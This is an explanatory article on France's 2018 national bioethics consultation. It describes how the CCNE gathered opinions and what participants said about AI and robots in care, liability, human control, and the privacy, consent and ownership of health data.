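# Artificial intelligence and health data in France's 2018 public consultation on bioethics

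## How the consultation was run and how it recorded opinions

The États généraux de la bioéthique of 2018 were a national public consultation in France on the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. The Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), the country's advisory ethics committee for the life sciences and health, ran it between January and May, before Parliament revised the bioethics law. People could speak at regional meetings or write on a website, and organisations could ask for a hearing. One of the nine themes was artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, and another was health data.

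The main record of what people said is the CCNE's synthesis report, *Rapport de synthèse* (2018). The committee adopted it unanimously on 31 May and published it on 5 June, according to *États généraux de la bioéthique*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The CCNE drew no representative samples, and it warned in the report's introduction that the result does not necessarily reflect the opinion of the general population.

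### The legal basis

President François Mitterrand created the CCNE in 1983 to give opinions on the ethical problems that advances in biology, medicine and health raise. The committee has forty members, about a third of them doctors and researchers, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament.

The bioethics laws set the rules for medical practice and research on the human body and the embryo. Parliament passed the first in 1988, on people who take part in clinical trials, and three more in 1994, one of them on the processing of health data. It revised the rules in 2004 and 2011. Before the 2011 revision, the Ministry of Health oversaw an earlier États généraux in 2009, where panels of citizens met in Rennes, Strasbourg and Marseille to discuss procreation, organ donation and stem cells.

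The 2011 law made the CCNE responsible for organising the consultation. Article 46 of the law requires a public debate, in the form of États généraux, before any bioethics reform. Before the debate, the CCNE must consult the relevant parliamentary committees and OPECST, Parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. After the debate, it presents a report for OPECST to evaluate. If no reform is planned, the CCNE must still hold a consultation at least once every five years. The article also provides for conferences of citizens, who are chosen to represent the diversity of society, receive training and then publish recommendations.

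Article 47 required Parliament to re-examine the whole law within seven years, a deadline that fell in 2018. The CCNE had already reported in 2014 on one public debate held under the new procedure, about the end of life. The duty still applies, and the CCNE held another general consultation in the first half of 2026, according to later minutes of the Assemblée nationale.

For several months, the committee had to collect other people's opinions instead of giving its own, which is its usual role. It published its own recommendations in September 2018 in a separate document, Opinion 129.

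### The nine themes

The CCNE chose the themes itself, before the public debate opened. Seven were fields in which it saw constant scientific and technological progress:

- research on the embryo and embryonic stem cells
- genetic testing and genomic medicine
- organ donation and transplantation
- neuroscience
- health data
- AI and robotics
- health and the environment

The other two were procreation and the end of life. The CCNE conceded that these did not really belong to bioethics, but it wanted to use the occasion to hear what people thought about them.

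AI and robotics had played no part in earlier revisions of the law. The CCNE added them because machines were taking on tasks that doctors and nurses used to do. It pointed to surgical robots and to an American algorithm that had matched experienced dermatologists at telling skin cancers from benign tumours. It also saw a gap in the law, because the rule on defective products no longer fits well when a program alters its initial programming as it learns. After an error, it may be unclear whether the doctor, the designer or nobody is liable. A 2018 report on AI led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had also just named health as one of four strategic sectors.

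The CCNE had published positions on the other eight themes before the debate began, but not on AI. Jean-François Eliaou, a deputy, and Annie Delmont-Koropoulis, a senator, pointed this out in *Évaluation, en application de l'article L. 1412-1-1 du code de la santé* (2019), OPECST's evaluation of the synthesis report. Participants therefore could not look up the organiser's position on AI as they could on embryo research.

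### Meetings, website, hearings and a panel of citizens

Regional ethics forums, which are attached to university hospitals, organised the local meetings. The CCNE counted 271 of them between January and the end of April, with about 21,000 participants. The forums were free to choose their subjects and methods. Most had experts introduce a topic and the audience respond, though some ran small discussion groups. About a third of the events were for young people. Each forum reported to the CCNE in one or more written summaries, which followed an agreed outline and listed the main arguments and the points on which participants agreed or disagreed. The CCNE left out events organised by others, including about twenty announced through its own website and many meetings held by Catholic associations.

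The website took contributions for 78 days, from 12 February to 30 April 2018. It drew 183,498 unique visitors, of whom 29,032 took part. They posted 64,985 contributions (new proposals, arguments for or against a proposal, and documents) and cast 832,773 votes. A 2017 consultation on food used the same software and ran for 114 days, but collected only 16,918 contributions from a similar number of visitors.

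For the hearings, the CCNE wrote to 400 organisations and agreed to hear any other that asked. It held 154 hearings: 88 with associations and interest groups, 36 with learned societies, 18 with large institutions, nine with religious or philosophical movements and three with companies or business groups. Each organisation submitted a paper beforehand, which was posted on the website, and then had an hour with at least three committee members. The members asked for clarification but did not debate. Separately, the committee had also met specialists at round tables, including one on digital technology, big data and AI.

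The polling firm Kantar Public recruited the Citizens' Committee, a group of 22 adults of varied age, sex, occupation and place of residence. The firm drew names at random from recruitment lists, turned away volunteers, and excluded anyone who worked for an association, union or political party. The committee met for eight days over four weekends. Its first task was to criticise the consultation while it was under way, so some members sat in on hearings and regional debates.

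The Citizens' Committee also chose, by majority vote, two subjects to study in depth, the end of life and genomics before conception. Its members had received a general introduction to all nine themes, but they gave no opinion on AI or health data. The committee was the only part of the consultation in which people who had not volunteered for a cause heard experts of their own choosing, debated over several weekends and wrote a conclusion, so the consultation produced no text of this kind on the digital themes.

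### How an opinion passed through the website

The CCNE opened the site with 115 proposals of its own, sorted under each theme into current issues, values and possible actions. One proposal on AI was that developments in medical robotics are liable to increase inequalities in access to care and in its quality. Registered visitors could vote on it by clicking "agree", "mixed" or "disagree", and could write arguments for or against it in separate open fields. Visitors also added 3,755 proposals. Moderators moved 345 contributions that broke the site's charter to a "bin", where people could still read them but they no longer counted.

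Cap Collectif, the company that had built the site, then read every contribution and drew up a map of the arguments and new proposals. It grouped similar arguments and did not consider how often each one recurred. Students on contract to the CCNE prepared first drafts of the synthesis report from this map, the regional summaries, and the papers and notes of the hearings. A drafting committee worked on the text, and the full committee corrected and approved it. The final report summarises everything that visitors wrote about robotics and inequality in one paragraph, which includes both the fear of a two-tier medicine and the hope that remote care might help areas short of doctors.

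The CCNE described the consultation as a collection of arguments and rejected a polling approach, because closed questions do not reveal why people hold their views. Its map therefore gave each argument one entry, however many people made it. A fear expressed by 300 people and a hope expressed by three would each have had one entry. This is a reasonable choice for a legislator looking for objections to a draft, since an argument made by three people may be better than one repeated by 300. But readers cannot recover the distribution of participants' views from the synthesis report. In its chapters on AI and on health data, the CCNE printed only the total number of votes cast, with no split between agreement and disagreement on any proposal.

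The committee did sometimes indicate how common an opinion was. Its account of the website uses phrases such as "many contributions" and "the majority of contributors" without giving figures, so these are best read as the drafters' impression. Among the proposals that visitors had added on AI, it singled out those that had provoked the most reactions.

The CCNE also left out the emotional parts of the testimony, including accounts of suffering, because it thought it could not convey them objectively.

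### The weight of the two digital themes

| | AI and robotics | Health data | All themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online contributions | 1,853 (2.9%) | 1,188 (1.8%) | 64,985 |
| Online participants | 4,512 (15.5%) | 2,730 (9.4%) | 29,032 |
| Online votes | 21,350 (2.6%) | 16,004 (1.9%) | 832,773 |
| Regional meetings | 30 (11%) | 21 (8%) | 271 |
| Hearings | 19 (12%) | 34 (22%) | 154 |

Procreation and the end of life drew 69% of all online contributions. Among the nine themes, AI ranked seventh by online contributions and health data ranked last. Both were more prominent offline, where AI accounted for about one in nine regional meetings and more than a fifth of the hearings touched on health data.

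Online, the AI theme drew 4,512 participants but only 1,853 contributions, so at least 2,659 participants (59%) only voted and wrote nothing on the theme. For health data, the same calculation gives at least 1,542 participants (56%). Because the synthesis report covers written arguments, most online participants on either theme appear in it only as part of a total.

The percentages in the table cannot be added across themes, because many people took part in several. The hearings overlap too. The CCNE assigned the 154 hearings to themes 392 times, and bodies such as the Conference of Bishops and the Academy of Medicine appear under every theme. Regional meetings may also overlap, as the forum in Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes listed neuroscience and AI as a single subject.

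Some figures also differ slightly, though not enough to matter. An annex gives 4,509 participants for AI where the chapter gives 4,512, and 1,187 contributions for health data where the chapter gives 1,188. More oddly, the chapter on AI counts no hearings of learned societies, yet attributes a recommendation to them. The most likely explanation is that the CCNE counted the national academies as institutions but called them learned societies in the text.

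The CCNE heard little from industry. It invited companies because they do much of the research on AI, but of the three business bodies it heard, one represented drug manufacturers and another Christian entrepreneurs. Only one specialised start-up, Therapixel, came to a hearing, although the committee had asked others.

### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism came from the CCNE itself, which wrote that the people who volunteer opinions in such an exercise are mostly activists and people who already know the subject, so how often a position appears is no measure of its support in the country. It also admitted that it had struggled to reach the most vulnerable people and those least aware of the issues. Eliaou and Delmont-Koropoulis wrote that the online consultation and the Citizens' Committee were not at all statistically representative, and that Parliament should use the results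 only qualitatively. They noted that the website excluded people who do not use the internet and let one person post any number of contributions.

The CCNE listed complaints about access to the website, its moderation, undefined terms and the vagueness of some of the committee's own proposals, and did not dispute them. One example of a vague proposal, from the AI theme, was that robotics makes the work of medical teams easier, but that it is hard to define what will remain the province of medicine. Someone who agreed with the first half and disagreed with the second had no obvious way to vote, so even a full count of the votes on this proposal would have been hard to interpret.

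The Citizens' Committee considered public mobilisation a weak point of the consultation. It blamed the difficulty of the questions and a communication budget it thought too small to make use of social media. The CCNE had opened Twitter and Facebook accounts, but it agreed that a lack of money had constrained it. The entire consultation cost about €800,000, according to a June 2018 estimate, and planning for publicity had begun only shortly before the launch. In its defence, the CCNE counted 315 press articles, 35 television items and 74 radio broadcasts. It had also briefed about sixty journalists in March, partly to draw attention to the harder and less visible themes.

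The design of the site may partly explain the low turnout on digital questions. The home page displayed the number of participants under each theme. The Citizens' Committee said these counts drew visitors towards the most popular subjects, and it asked the CCNE to remove them in future. Nobody tested this claim. The counts may have reinforced the popularity of some subjects, but procreation was also among the most common subjects at the regional meetings, which had no counter, although the organisers set the programme there. The novelty of the digital questions probably mattered more. The CCNE gave this as the reason associations had said little about AI, and it thought that a lack of technical and legal information had kept the discussion of health data at the level of general principles.

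The Citizens' Committee found most of the regional debates well run but reported that activists had dominated some. It suggested drawing participants by lot or refusing group registrations. It also regretted that the CCNE had published only the organisations' own papers and no transcripts of the hearings. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot compare what an organisation said at its hearing with the CCNE's summary.

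The CCNE appointed Louis Schweitzer, a former head of France's anti-discrimination authority, as mediator to handle complaints during the consultation. He received 152 and answered them in eleven public letters. The Citizens' Committee took the small number of complaints as a sign that the consultation had gone smoothly, though it could also mean that much of the country had not noticed it.

### OPECST's evaluation

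In their July 2019 evaluation, Eliaou and Delmont-Koropoulis judged the consultation by five values that France's national commission for public debate applies to its own work: independence, neutrality, transparency, equal treatment and argument. They praised the CCNE for organising the debate rigorously and for the quality of its synthesis report. They treated the committee's independence as established by statute. Some critics said the scientists and doctors on the CCNE were too close in outlook to those who might ask for looser rules. The rapporteurs replied that the committee publishes its opinions with its reasoning, so anyone can contest them, and that it would be paradoxical to give the job to a body with no expertise.

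The rapporteurs were less satisfied with the choice of themes in advance, which they thought could raise a question of neutrality, especially as two of the nine lay outside the explicit scope of the 2011 law. In their view, those two themes had shaped the whole debate, and the scientific advances that were supposed to justify it had become secondary. They also objected that the CCNE had spoken only informally to OPECST's leaders beforehand, although the law required it to seek an opinion. Consulting OPECST properly, they thought, might have brought in the national commission for public debate and eased the shortage of money for publicity. They also had strong reservations about the Citizens' Committee's proposal to attach a permanent panel of citizens to the CCNE.

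Their short passage on AI mostly restates the CCNE's findings that people saw promise in the technology, feared it would dehumanise medicine and wanted a human being to take the final decision. They added that the consultation's results on the scientific themes were close, and in places identical, to what they had heard in their own inquiry into the 2011 law, which they attributed partly to the dominance of experts in both exercises. For AI this explanation is only partly convincing, since the regional debates on it attracted young audiences in particular and the CCNE heard few specialists. The explanation can't be checked from the synthesis report, which merges the views of laypeople and professionals within each channel.

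## What participants said about AI and robots in care

The CCNE put eleven proposals about AI to the public on its website, none of which contained the words "artificial intelligence". The first two were about robotics, one in relation to the work of medical teams and the other in relation to inequalities in care. The next four each named a value: equality of care, safety, responsibility for medical acts, and the need for humanity. The last five were possible measures, including training for health workers, a boundary between the tasks of robots and those of staff, and the development of "social robots", which keep people company.

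The CCNE's glossary defines a robot as a machine that can act on the physical world and interact with people. It defines AI as programs that perform tasks people have so far done better, because the tasks require perception, memory and critical reasoning. A program that looks for anomalies in a brain scan is therefore AI but not a robot, and the CCNE reported in 2018 that such programs already matched or outperformed radiologists. The proposals focused visitors' attention on machines at the bedside, which may partly explain why they wrote so much about companionship and empathy. But the regional forums set their own programmes and participants there raised the same worries, so the wording is probably not the main reason.

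### Two regional accounts

The regional meetings on AI drew especially young people and produced few concrete recommendations, according to the CCNE. Participants talked more about the uses of AI than AI itself. They broadly agreed that machines are useful in health care as long as they remain accessories with defined tasks. Meetings that covered AI often covered other subjects too. About a quarter of all regional debates dealt with genomics, often together with AI and health data, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bioéthique, fin d'une consultation citoyenne dominée par les sujets sur l'AMP*.

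The forum in Occitanie, the region of Toulouse and Montpellier, had two themes, AI and genetic prediction. Its calendar, Espace éthique LR's *États généraux de la bioéthique en Occitanie* (2018), listed the AI theme as connected patients, e-health and applications of AI. The forum held 13 events on the two themes, with 883 participants. Some were lectures followed by debate, for 100 or 200 people. Others were workshops of three to four hours for about thirty people, chaired by a journalist, with one or two specialists to answer technical questions. Health professionals could not take part in the workshops. Jacques Lagarrigue, vice-president of the forum's advisory council, described this method to deputies at a hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de l'Espace de réflexion éthique Occitanie* (2019). He said that most participants were between 50 and 70, except at sessions aimed at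 the young. The public in Occitanie was therefore mostly different from the one the CCNE describes.

According to Taboulet and Vigne (2019), in *La participation dans l'élaboration et l'évaluation des politiques scientifiques*, participants in the Occitanie meetings said that machines, like people, are fallible. They wanted patients to be free to choose and to refuse, access to new techniques to be fair, and people to have human contact when they receive a result. The summary covers genetics as well as AI, so the demand for human contact could have come from discussion of either.

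In the north-east, a forum at Villers-lès-Nancy on 29 March 2018 offered up to 110 people a choice of twenty workshops. A facilitator in each wrote down the values and proposals that came up, and the regional health agency, ARS Grand Est, published the notes as *Forum ouvert de bioéthique* (2018). In one workshop, eleven participants discussed whether they would accept a diagnosis from an AI system. They listed thirteen values, from performance to trust, and seven proposals, including defined responsibilities and access for all, but the notes don't record whether they would accept such a diagnosis.

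### Human control

"Garder la main", roughly "to keep hold of the controls", was the consultation's phrase for human control, meaning that a person, nearly always a doctor, makes the decision even when a machine advises. Participants in the regional meetings said that AI may suggest a diagnosis, but that the doctor must make the final one, announce it and start the treatment. Website visitors did not want AI to have any power to decide. They wrote that machines should offer the doctor several options, and some added that doctor and patient must both stay free to disregard an algorithm's result. Associations and religious or philosophical movements also demanded human control at their hearings, where one association called AI potentially "liberating" if it serves people and society.

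According to the Assemblée nationale, Lagarrigue told deputies that participants in every Occitanie debate on the subject had very strongly demanded that a health professional remain in charge. They did not want a machine to inform them and decide for them on its own. He said this applied to chatbots, robots and systems that do not yet exist as much as to algorithms.

Some of the reasons were that a robot depends on its designer's choices, that computer systems fail, and that hackers can attack them. Another was that a program may leave out the patient's history and feelings. Regional participants accepted that diagnostic tools may be more reliable than a doctor in certain cases, but worried that doctors would then rely on them completely.

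That concession raises a difficulty that nobody in the CCNE's account resolved. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tumour is malignant, a tool that is right more often than the doctor overall must also be right more often when the two disagree. Giving the doctor the last word then reduces accuracy, unless the doctor can tell which disagreements come from information the tool lacked. The CCNE had touched on this before the debate, when it asked whether a learning machine might be granted a "presumption of perfection" while the doctor's diagnosis came to seem approximate. A few regional participants argued for using health data, saying that access to the best medicine is also a right and that refusing to exploit data delays knowledge that taxes have paid for.

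Giving the doctor the final say is also different from giving it to the patient. One association feared that AI would increase doctors' power over patients and prevent shared decisions. Representatives of a spiritual movement wanted society to deliberate openly on how algorithms work and who regulates them, so that a minority would not decide alone. These were isolated remarks at the hearings, but they point to a weakness in the idea that humans should have the final say, which leaves open who would be in control.

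Some website visitors also wanted people to always be able to unplug AI, as a physical safeguard. This would help if a machine were visibly out of control, but less if a program's errors were hard to notice. Others appealed to the three laws of robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The laws assume that a machine can recognise harm, which a program fails to do when it mistakes a cancer for a harmless mole.

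Visitors also raised transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, which the CCNE's proposals had left out. Opposition to it was prominent among the added proposals that drew the most reactions. Many saw enhancement as an attack on human integrity and wanted controls on it. The CCNE heard the French transhumanist association, though its annex does not list AI among the subjects of that hearing. Some visitors objected to the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests a machine that reasons independently, and they asked for another name.

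### The care relationship

Dehumanisation was the fear that participants voiced in every channel, by which they meant that medicine would treat the patient as a set of symptoms and that human exchange with doctors and nurses would shrink or disappear. At the regional meetings, some described AI as a third party in a relationship that used to involve two people. Website visitors wrote that a machine can simulate comfort and compassion but cannot feel them, and that human dignity entitles every patient to human attention. A few, however, thought that a sufficiently intelligent robot could show some empathy.

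But participants hoped just as often that machines could take over repetitive work and leave staff more time for patients. A workshop on robots at Villers-lès-Nancy gave the example of a robot delivering the meal while the carer talks to the patient. Its ten participants also wanted robots to lift heavy loads and help prevent infections in hospital, according to ARS Grand Est.

The two sides disagreed about how hospitals would use the time that AI and robots free up. A hospital can give staff more time to talk with patients or it can cut a post, and the choice depends more on budgets and managers than on the technology. Several website visitors wrote that the spread of AI must not become a pretext for reducing staff. In the CCNE's account, nobody proposed a way to enforce this, such as a minimum number of carers for each patient.

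Social robots divided people more sharply. Supporters on the website wrote that patients like the robots, and that they relieve loneliness and give people some extra independence. They cited care homes for the elderly in Japan. Critics answered that the robots offer an illusion of human relations and cannot replace a family's support. Regional participants spoke of an "illusion of reciprocity" that masks loneliness, and asked what would become of jobs in personal care.

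The eight participants in the workshop on conversation robots in care homes, also held at Villers-lès-Nancy, were mostly against the robots. They accepted robots for games or as a tool used by a carer, but not for conversation, which they thought would make old people lonelier. They wanted nobody to have a robot imposed on them, and they wanted an outside body, such as the health agency, to control the programming. As alternatives, they suggested hiring unemployed people, encouraging contact between generations and adjusting relatives' working hours so that they could visit. When all the forum's participants voted with stickers for the morning discussions they found most important, this one received 7 votes and the one on help for family carers received 33.

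The AI chapter of the CCNE's report gives the arguments for and against social robots, but the general conclusions state only, under the heading of reaffirmed ethical principles, that robots are a form of illusion of human relations and can never make up for loneliness. A legislator who read only the conclusions would think participants agreed on this.

Regional participants also disagreed about what a robot should look like. Older people and those heading for careers in health care wanted as little resemblance to a human being as possible, so that the machine would not distort the relationship. School pupils shared the worry but wanted a strong resemblance, to make care feel less dehumanised. Participants in the workshop on conversation robots wanted no human form at all. The CCNE does not report how many people held each view. Since nobody reports having shown participants actual robots,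 these preferences probably reflect how people imagine robots more than how they would react to one.

### Responsibility for errors

At almost every regional meeting, participants asked who would be responsible for a medical error involving a machine. They were clear that it should not be the machine itself, because they saw robots as tools and objects with no claim to a legal status of their own. Website visitors firmly rejected an "electronic personality" for robots, which would make the machine itself legally responsible, because they believed people must not shift their responsibilities onto it. The workshop on robots at Villers-lès-Nancy took the slightly weaker position that a robot should not be the *only* one held responsible for an error.

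Participants did not agree beyond that point. Website visitors said that only the doctors who use a machine and the people who design it can be liable. They wanted doctors to keep full responsibility, and programmers and designers to carry a legal liability that Parliament would apportion according to the failures in the software. Some suggested financial penalties, and others a collective responsibility. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because if doctors remain fully responsible, no share of the responsibility is left for designers. Visitors also warned that more lawsuits would damage the relationship between doctors and patients.

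Regional participants did not want a special liability regime for robots, but they could not say how far doctors, designers and programmers should each be liable under the ordinary rules. Several associations asked for laws to define human responsibilities clearly. In its conclusions, the CCNE left the question open and called for the chain of responsibility to be defined.

The participants' hesitation seems reasonable, since lawyers had no ready answer either. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a witness reviewed the existing French liability regimes, which cover harm caused by other people, animals, defective products and things in one's keeping, and concluded that none of them suited AI.

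Many also wanted to prevent errors. Website visitors proposed inspections by specialists, backup algorithms and European certification for any use of AI on people. The CCNE compared some of these safety measures to the authorisation a medicine needs before sale, and contributors noted that they could be expensive. Some asked whether the machines were useful at all.

### Equal access

Participants took equal access to mean that everyone should receive care of the same quality, wherever they live and whatever they earn. Discussion centred on "medical deserts", the French term for areas short of doctors. At the regional meetings, some presented AI as a remedy because it is always available, fast, and cheaper than certain health professionals. Others insisted that it could only complement a doctor's work, there as elsewhere. Many website visitors feared that AI and robots would become the only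 answer to the shortage, and reminded the state of its duty to guarantee equal care.

The disagreement partly depends on what each side compares AI with. An algorithm looks like progress to a patient who would otherwise wait months or see nobody, but like a poor substitute to one who thinks the town should have a doctor. Both can be right, though the first argument could weaken the political pressure to provide doctors. The CCNE likewise concluded that AI might offer solutions for areas short of doctors, but that it would not be "the" solution and should not justify cutting posts.

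The twelve participants in the workshop on telemedicine and medical deserts called a video consultation on its own a degraded form of care, and wanted a person present with the patient. On that condition, they would accept trials of new methods in underserved areas, with monitoring and follow-up. They added that telemedicine must support a political plan for the area and cannot replace one, according to ARS Grand Est.

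Participants also saw causes of inequality other than distance. Regional participants thought that people with little technical knowledge would be left behind, and some website visitors expected that only large institutions would get the new tools. They proposed fair funding, research aimed at reducing inequalities, and investment by the public health insurance system. Others said that fear of inequality should not slow the technology down.

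### What the institutions added

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the Haute Autorité de santé, which evaluates health products and medical practice, devoted much of their submissions to AI. Like the public, they wanted humans to stay in control, but they described the threats to that control more precisely. An algorithm can be so opaque that its users cannot tell how it reached a result, and people who cannot check a result tend either to trust it too much or to stop feeling responsible for it.

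The CNIL answered with two principles, loyalty and vigilance, which the CCNE attributes only to "one of the organisations" it heard. Loyalty means that an algorithm must do what its operator says it does, and that the operator is not entirely free to choose its criteria. Vigilance means guarding against excessive trust, especially in systems that learn, because they are harder to inspect. Vigilance fills a gap in the public's formula, because a doctor who approves every suggestion without thinking isn't really making the final decision.

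Participants in the institutional hearings also called on designers to make results as interpretable and explainable as possible, so that users can understand what a recommendation rests on. They wanted users to be able to run a learning system with its learning switched off. They also wanted designers to prevent any bias from turning a recommendation into an automatic decision where a person was meant to intervene. The CNIL wanted ethics training for everyone involved, from designers to citizens, and mediation to help users understand the systems.

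Consent to the use of an algorithm is separate from consent to the use of one's data. Participants in these hearings said that before an invasive procedure or a clinical trial, patients must be able to learn about the algorithm behind the doctor's proposal. At least, they should know what information or reasoning the doctor relied on. At the end of the consultation, the CCNE still listed informed consent as an open question, since it is hard to see how patients can consent to systems this complex.

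The developers of such systems barely appear in this part of the chapter, because the CCNE heard only one specialised start-up. One body that the CCNE calls a learned society, probably a national academy, wanted a publicly funded organisation to decide which types of data and algorithms health care should use.

### A skin-lesion algorithm in a town with few doctors

The CCNE's own example, an American algorithm that matched dermatologists at recognising skin cancer in 2017, illustrates the scope of these views. Health professionals now use AI to read images and assist diagnosis, and patients use it to find information about illnesses and treatments, according to Espace de réflexion éthique Occitanie's *Questionnements (éthiques) sur l'intelligence artificielle en santé*. In a hypothetical case, a nurse in a town with no dermatologist photographs a patient's mole, and a program of this kind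 classifies it as benign or suspicious.

Participants would say that a doctor should decide. The nearest doctor may be a general practitioner, who probably recognises fewer skin cancers than the program does. That doctor's signature would satisfy the rule but add little safety. A dermatologist elsewhere could check every image, but patients would then have to wait for that dermatologist. If the dermatologist checked only the images the program flagged as suspicious, the program would in effect decide alone on all the others. Participants did not discuss which of these arrangements they would accept as human control.

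Participants also left unclear who should inform the patient. Regional participants wanted the doctor to announce the diagnosis. At the hearings on health data, some organisations asked that a doctor give every diagnosis in person, not by telemedicine. The patient would then still have to travel, and the program would save little. The workshop on medical deserts proposed a more practical arrangement, with a person beside the patient and a specialist at a distance, but it did not say which of them should explain the algorithm's part in the result.

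The institutions' rule on consent has a gap here too. Removing a mole is invasive but photographing one is not, so a patient with a suspicious result would learn about the algorithm before surgery. A patient with a benign result might never hear of it, even though they would be in danger if the program had missed a cancer.

Website visitors wanted to distinguish malfunctions, for which the designer might be responsible, from medical errors, for which the doctor would be. But a program can work as intended and still miss a small share of cancers, as dermatologists do. The designer could then point to the published error rate, and the general practitioner could say the program was a better judge than they were. A doctor who overruled a correct warning would be easier to blame, and doctors who knew this would have a reason to follow the program even when they doubted it.

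## What participants said about health data

Programs like the one that classifies moles learn from the data of many other patients, and developers who want better results collect more data and keep it longer. People at the regional meetings on AI often asked what happened to this data and whether patients had agreed to its use. These questions were also central to the separate theme of health data.

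### What counts as health data

The CCNE defined health data as all data that others collect about a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes examination results, biological samples, medical images and genomes. Hospitals and health insurers hold much of this data. Connected devices, such as watches and sensors that send measurements over the internet, now collect more of it outside medical settings.

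In 2018, French law specifically protected data from medical care, and medical secrecy bound every health professional who handled it. Data from a phone app or a social network had only the general protection that European law gave to personal data.

Combining data sets undermines this distinction. The CCNE noted that most of the data is not very sensitive by itself but can become so when linked to other data. A single supermarket receipt reveals little about a person's health, but a company that linked a year of receipts to the person's location and sleep patterns might infer pregnancy or depression without seeing a medical file. Some website visitors concluded that health data cannot be separated from other data once algorithms can match them in this way.

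Participants constantly asked for data to be anonymous. People often use that word for both anonymisation and pseudonymisation, which the CCNE's glossary distinguishes. Anonymisation irreversibly prevents anyone from identifying the person. Pseudonymisation removes the identity, but it can be recovered using additional information that is kept separately and protected. A hospital that replaces names with code numbers and locks away the list matching them has pseudonymised its records. Even if it destroyed the list, a birth date, a postcode and a rare disease might together still identify one patient.

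Some website visitors wondered how far they could trust whoever keeps the codes that link data to individuals. This concern applies to pseudonymised data, since anonymised data has no such codes. Organisations at the hearings asked whether researchers should report their findings to the people who supplied the data. Ten participants in a workshop at Villers-lès-Nancy asked whether a scientific discovery could justify lifting anonymity, according to ARS Grand Est's *Rapport des ateliers Forum ouvert de bioéthique* (2018). Complete anonymity would prevent researchers from warning a patient about a treatable disease, because nobody would have the codes needed to identify the patient.

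### Property or common good

Website visitors disagreed about who owns health data. Some thought anonymised data no longer belongs to individuals and becomes a common good. Others thought it always belongs to the person it came from, who must be free to decide whether to hand it over and who uses it.

The common-good argument depends on anonymisation being irreversible. Many visitors suspected that irreversible anonymisation was utopian, given how easily people can now be re-identified. If they are right, the data remains personal even after it is anonymised.

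Genetic data is hard to treat as individual property. Some visitors pointed out that a person's health data also concerns their descendants, which might limit the right to give it away. For example, a woman who sends her genome to a company also discloses part of her children's without their agreement. At one regional meeting on genomics, however, participants heard that the genome is at the core of the human being and is not a common good. This raised the question of who owns a person's genetic information if that person does not.

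Many of the website visitors who claimed ownership of their health data did not want it sold. The CCNE had suggested on the site that private companies might pay people for using their data. Visitors wanted a ban on commercial use instead, though one proposed that drug companies return any profits from the data to research. At Villers-lès-Nancy, participants in the data workshop asked whether any payment should go to the individual or to the public health insurance system. In the workshop on diagnosis by AI, six participants opposed selling health data to Google to develop an AI system and four were in favour.

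Most of these people seem to have wanted control over how others use their data. The law can grant such control without treating data as property, and a 2016 French law had already affirmed the principle that individuals control their own data.

### Consent that nobody reads

Participants in every channel wanted real consent. On the website, they asked for explicit agreement, not "a distracted click to get rid of 20 pages of incomprehensible clauses", and wanted to know beforehand what the data would be used for. In effect, they asked for online consent to meet the same standard as in medicine, where patients must understand what a doctor proposes and decide freely.

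Many doubted that anyone could meet this standard. Organisations at the hearings said that patients often just tick a box or read the general terms, without knowing how digital tools work. Participants at one hearing mentioned people with diabetes, who send their data to third parties they can't clearly identify, sometimes without knowing it. Before the debate, the CCNE had pointed out that the value of large data sets lies partly in uses nobody has thought of yet, so the person asking for consent may be unable to state a precise purpose.

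Better information would help people who do not understand what they are agreeing to, but not those who understand and aren't in a position to refuse. Some visitors expected that people would soon need a connected device or an app, and have to hand over their data, to get ordinary services. Others replied that users bear some responsibility, because they accept monitoring in exchange for services from insurers and companies.

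Organisations at the hearings wanted people whose data was collected in childhood to give their own consent once they came of age.

### Privacy against research

At the regional meetings, most participants put data protection first, even at the expense of research and the collective interest, and even if it partly restricted people's freedom. The CCNE gave no count. Other participants feared that too much protection would hold back research.

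The boldest version of this second view came from participants at meetings on AI who objected to delaying knowledge that taxes have paid for. They wanted bioethics to move beyond consent and privacy. Their argument is serious because delays harm real patients, as leaks do, even though nobody can say in advance who a delay will harm. But the appeal to taxes supports public research better than it supports giving the data to a private company.

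The views of regional participants and website visitors overlapped. The protection that regional participants wanted included a ban on using health data outside research. Many website visitors favoured sharing data to speed up medical research, provided that it was fully anonymous and that people had agreed. The main disagreement was about how much research should give up to meet these conditions. Some visitors noted that anonymous data is less useful because it loses quality, and others recognised that strict security could paralyse projects that would improve everyone's health. A few opposed any sharing, arguing that patients trust their doctors because doctors keep their secrets.

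Excessive protection can also hinder care. At the hearings, organisations gave the example of a USB card holding a patient's essential data for emergencies. Some patients would find it useful, but the rules did not allow it.

### Insurers, banks and the state

Participants expressed distrust of insurers and banks throughout the consultation. Regional participants very often mentioned insurers' use of health data, and many at meetings on genomics cited mortgage application forms as an example. They wanted to prohibit banks, insurers and employers from asking whether someone had taken a genetic test or what it had shown. French law already barred insurers from requiring such tests. Organisations at the hearings complained that some health questionnaires from insurers and banks undermined medical secrecy, and suggested that people be able to consult trusted third parties about them.

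Participants also feared that private telemedicine platforms, which offer video consultations, would exploit vulnerable people. Speakers at the hearings singled out psychiatry as especially sensitive.

Most regional participants wanted the public service to protect health data and run digital health. They broadly trusted the state to regulate exchanges of data, and were very surprised to learn how powerless it was in some areas. Some asked for a French storage system so that "a bit of them" would not go to data centres abroad, particularly those of large private companies.

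Website visitors trusted the state less. They accepted that public institutions should use data for research, but some suspected that the authorities would use it mainly to serve financial interests or to manage health care on accounting grounds. Storing data in France would keep it away from some foreign companies but would not limit what French insurers or public bodies could do with it.

### Telemedicine and connected devices

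Regional participants found devices easier to picture than databases, and they spent much of their discussion on telemedicine and connected objects. They saw advantages in sensors that help doctors adjust a treatment and in video consultations that relieve isolation. But one participant asked how to perceive a doctor's empathy through a screen. Others dreaded being alone with a stream of measurements they could not interpret, and suggested creating jobs to help patients, such as assistants for video-consultation booths.

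Participants also feared being forced to use connected devices, because anyone who declined one might get worse care if the devices became the normal way to monitor patients. Some therefore proposed a right to refuse a device and still receive the best available alternative. Visitors to the consultation website suggested that a medical authority certify connected health devices, to stop manufacturers from collecting data without the user's knowledge.

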